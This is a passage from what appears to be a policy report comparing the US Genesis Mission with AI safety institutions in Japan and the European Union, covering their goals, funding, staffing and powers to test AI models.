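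The main plan for Genesis was to build a single AI platform that could use the government's scientific data (McKenzie, 2025). The Department of Energy had the laboratories and supercomputers for this, at sites including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. In that respect Genesis was closer to the Atomic Energy Commission than to the Manhattan Project, because it started with laboratories that were already running.

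Genesis also had a much less definite goal. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and return them. Genesis aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which will be very hard to measure. The executive order set no budget either. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that a year later the mission's director, Darío Gil, had been asking Congress for more money for months. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil rejected claims that the Energy Department was diverting research funds to Genesis. If the claims were right, some of the mission's apparent growth would have come at the expense of other science.

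The clearest result so far is a large set of research projects, 297 in the first year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In October 2026 the department announced $159 million for projects in their second phase and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). These awards show that the department can choose projects and distribute money quickly, but they don't yet show that scientists have become more productive.

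There is also no good evidence that Genesis has added to the government's ability to test AI for risk. Its stated purpose is to use AI in research. It could help indirectly, because the Energy Department's laboratories have computers and weapons experts that NIST lacks. The Institute for Progress expects the AI centre and the department to develop some tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks together. That would require an agreement between them, which a larger science programme would not automatically produce.

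### Japan and the European Union

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on computer security and professional training. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company and had earlier worked at IBM. The institute relied heavily on several ministries and research bodies, which shared the work, and its early publications were mainly guides to testing AI systems. This arrangement kept initial costs low but left the institute with only about 30 staff in 2025. In December that year, the government set a goal of about 200, to match Britain's institute.

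The European Union's AI Office, founded in early 2024, started with a law to enforce, the EU's AI Act. Under the Act it can demand information about general-purpose models and access to test them, a power the British and American institutes lack. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the models' developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission puts the office's staff at more than 125, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and they have many other duties under the Act. In 2025 the office sought bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing dangerous abilities in models. It will need enough technical staff to judge that work, since a company facing a large fine will have good reason to challenge a weak test.
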